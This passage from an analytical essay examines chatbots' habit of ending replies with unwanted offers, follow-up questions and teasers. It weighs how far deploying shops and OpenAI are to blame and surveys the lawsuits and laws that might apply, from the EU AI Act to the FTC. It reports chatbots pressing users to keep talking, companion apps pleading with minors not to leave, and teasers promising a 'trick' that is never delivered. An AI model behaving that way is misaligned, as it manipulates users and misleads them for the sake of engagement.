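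In the first case the customer loses, because the shop's instruction outranks theirs. OpenAI gives companies that deploy its models broad latitude and trusts that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument is reasonable for someone choosing a jacket, who can easily go to another shop, but much weaker for someone who has already paid and needs a refund from this one.

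In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its chatbot to steer customers towards Acme's products if they ask about other stores. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the correct reply begins, "No, but I can tell you more about our similar products". OpenAI evidently regards that much salesmanship as the shop's decision.

If the shop wrote nothing about offers, the customer's "No thanks" overrides the default that produced them. By continuing to make them, the model has departed from the Spec, and the fault begins with OpenAI. But the shop deployed the chatbot, and its staff could have tested it in an afternoon by holding twenty conversations and declining an offer in each. They could also have added a line to the prompt and, if that didn't work, filtered out the offers or changed supplier. After a month of complaints, I would blame the shop about as much as OpenAI.

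A shop that did tell the model to stop has a better excuse, though it still chooses to keep the chatbot running. Vague prompts are probably the most common case. A shop that asks for "helpful" promotion hasn't said it wants to pester people, and OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording. The shop could have prevented the problem with a clearer prompt, and OpenAI could have prevented it with a model that better inferred the shop's intent.

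The customer can't tell these cases apart, because they see the replies but not the prompt. OpenAI says that companies using its API, such as the shop, may not know whether OpenAI has added system messages or what those messages contain. In practice, the customer should complain to the shop, which can change its prompt the same day, and the shop should report to OpenAI whatever a prompt can't fix.

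### Whether an accident is an excuse

"We didn't intend it" is a good answer to an accusation of manipulation. A company that rewarded further messages to keep people talking would have put its own interests ahead of its users'. If the offers arose because raters slightly preferred friendly endings, the company would have made a mistake, and it would be fair to judge it less harshly. But people who are tired of the offers also want to know who should have prevented them and who should stop them now.

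The developer caused the default, whether it was deliberate or a side effect of training, because it chose the example dialogues, the raters, the training signals and the version to release. Users had little part in it, unless they picked a chatty personality in the settings. Someone who causes a problem without being careless usually has a duty to fix it but doesn't deserve much blame. For example, a restaurant whose supplier mislabelled an ingredient still has to replace the meal.

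Failing to test is a separate fault, and its seriousness depends on how much work the test takes and what reasons there are to run it. Counting offers takes little work. An outside researcher did it for eight models in March 2026, and a developer could do the same before every release. Forum complaints in 2023 had already given OpenAI a reason to run such a test.

OpenAI tests how well its models follow its written rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of these tests, which OpenAI says tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Such a test could catch a model that answers a goodbye with another question, but it could easily miss one that makes a reasonable offer in two-thirds of its replies, because each offer looks fine by itself. To catch this, OpenAI would need to measure how often offers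 occur and decide how many are too many.

Leaving a problem in place is harder to excuse than either of these once the company knows about it. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its current models do, which gives outsiders a rough deadline. The October 2025 edition included the line about questions that merely keep the conversation going, but ChatGPT was writing teasers more than four months later. Teasers aren't always questions, so OpenAI could say they didn't break the rule as written, but they clearly go against its purpose.

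A company may still have a good reason to wait, because removing offers could make the model worse at something more important, much as OpenAI feared when it kept the March version of GPT-4o. Waiting can be the right choice when the harm is small, but it is a decision to keep the behaviour, and the company should be willing to defend it.

Developers have three reasonable replies. One is that users can change their settings. If the settings worked, this would answer most complaints about ChatGPT from people who know where to look. It wouldn't help the shop's customer, who has no settings, and would do little for people who don't realise the follow-up questions and offers are optional.

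Another argument, and the one I find most persuasive, is that tastes differ. Newcomers may need suggestions that experts find tiresome, which is a good reason to make some offers by default. It doesn't justify repeating them after a refusal, because the user has then made their taste clear. It also gives little support to teasers, because the original answer could have included the extra fact for anyone who would enjoy it.

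Finally, developers can't foresee every habit, and OpenAI's goblins are a good example. OpenAI also says that no training process can cover every situation that comes up in real use. This excuses the first appearance of a habit, and perhaps the weeks it takes to notice and understand it, but not closing offers that continue years after the first complaints.

The harm from any single offer is tiny. If ChatGPT's unwanted offers took five seconds of each user's time a week, the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025 would together lose about 79 years every week. That loss would justify assigning a few employees to fix the problem, but no individual user would lose enough to sue over.

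### What the EU ban covers

Many of the laws that might apply to follow-ups don't require proof that a company meant to cause harm. These laws mostly don't cover ordinary offers, but for reasons other than intent.

| Law | Is proof of intent necessary? | What else limits it | Does it reach an ordinary closing offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not | Significant harm | Almost certainly not |
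| US product liability | Not for most claims | Usually injury | No |
| Companion-chatbot laws in California and Washington | Generally not | Type of chatbot, and often the user's age | Generally not |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Sometimes | Type of service | Probably not |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | No | Substantial injury or an important deception | Unlikely, but it might reach a false teaser |

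The EU ban has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting ..." of a person or group, according to the text quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from the words "or the effect" that the ban does not require intention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also says that the ban applies when nobody intended to manipulate.

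The word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument. A developer could say that a behavior that emerged from training isn't a purposeful technique, whatever its effect. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban aren't binding, as the law firm Wiggin points out, so a court could read the text more narrowly.

Follow-ups would rarely meet this standard, because the behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Spending half an hour reading about celebrities with heart valves isn't significant harm. A companion app that sent a suicidal teenager messages begging them not to log off might well meet the standard, even if nobody at the company had written those messages.

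### What the American lawsuits have decided

Product-liability law lets people sue over harm from defective products. In a strict-liability claim, the plaintiff has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless or meant to cause it. In a negligence claim, the main issue is whether a reasonably careful company would have foreseen the harm and prevented it. A developer could therefore lose under either theory even if it never intended the chatbot's habit.

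The best-known case about a companion app ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long use of the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let several claims go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The dismissal is consistent with intent being harder to prove than a defect, though the judge may have had other reasons.

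In her order, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she also treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction matters for follow-ups. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, so this wasn't a finding that the app was defective.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's (The Daily Record, *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits*, 2026). The court then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No court decided whether Character.AI's design had caused the death.

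It isn't clear whether a closing offer would count as expression or as a design feature under Judge Conway's distinction. A company could call it expression because it consists of words. A plaintiff would reply that ending nearly every answer with an offer is a design feature, like a video site starting the next clip automatically. A recent social media ruling gives that argument some support. On 9 June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a minor. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Even if the ruling stands, it would probably apply more easily to suggestion buttons than to sentences the model writes.

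Raine v. OpenAI is the closest of these cases to the complaints about ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They accuse OpenAI of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict-liability and negligence claims over the design and the lack of warnings. The October amendment also changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, Ostrovsky (2025) reported for Time. In a case like this, intent may affect the amount of damages more than whether the company has to pay them.

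The dispute about accidents also arises in the legal case over Adam's death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things, and says he broke its terms of service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answers that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

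Other plaintiffs make the accusation more bluntly. The Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Jacob Irwin, calls his delusional disorder the predictable result of deliberate design, "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case". A suit filed by October 2026 over the death of a 15-year-old alleges that ChatGPT is designed to maximise engagement (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026)). I give these claims little weight as evidence of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, because they come from people who are suing. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents, those could be much more informative.

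The California cases are still at an early stage. The state court has grouped twelve of them, including Raine, into one proceeding (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By June 2026 there were at least 18, and Florida had separately sued OpenAI, claiming it concealed safety risks (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of these steps is a ruling on whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

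OpenAI may also persuade a court that product liability law doesn't apply to ChatGPT. In October 2026, it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The suits in that court concern a mass shooting, not follow-ups, but the argument could affect every strict-liability claim. The plaintiffs amended their suits, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

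None of this would help somebody who is merely annoyed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes a New York gambling case, De Leon v. DraftKings. The judge dismissed claims about addictive design because New York law required a physical injury, and a few wasted minutes a day fall far short of that.

### Companion laws and consumer protection

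Legislators have mostly written rules for chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so the shop's chatbot would be exempt. ChatGPT could arguably fall under the definition, at least for people who use it as a companion.

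SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue. The law doesn't ban offers or teasers. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which could have covered many follow-ups on companion apps. Legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

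Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, comes closer to covering the retention messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied. It bars companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as feigning loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave. "I exist solely for you" would probably break that rule, but "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" might not, although it kept people talking longer in the experiment.

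China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It barred providers from making addiction or dependence a design goal, so a violation would depend on the provider's intent. But it also required emotional companionship services to let users leave easily and to stop promptly when asked, whatever the provider intended. A chatbot that pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye could violate the second requirement, while an offer after a factual answer would probably be outside the draft's scope.

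The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. The FTC used its power to study industries, so it didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. If it publishes the answers, they could show whether a company rewarded longer conversations.

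The FTC's general powers are broader than its inquiry and cover unfair and deceptive practices by almost any business, and the agency doesn't have to prove intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A small harm to millions of people can count as substantial. But users can ignore an offer, and some find offers useful, so the FTC would have a weak case against an ordinary "Would you like me to..."

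A teaser that promises something the chatbot can't deliver would make a better deception case. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. The "one trick" that changed each time a ChatGPT user asked for it might qualify. The FTC would have to make the novel argument that the false promise affected how people used or paid for the product, but it wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI had planned it.
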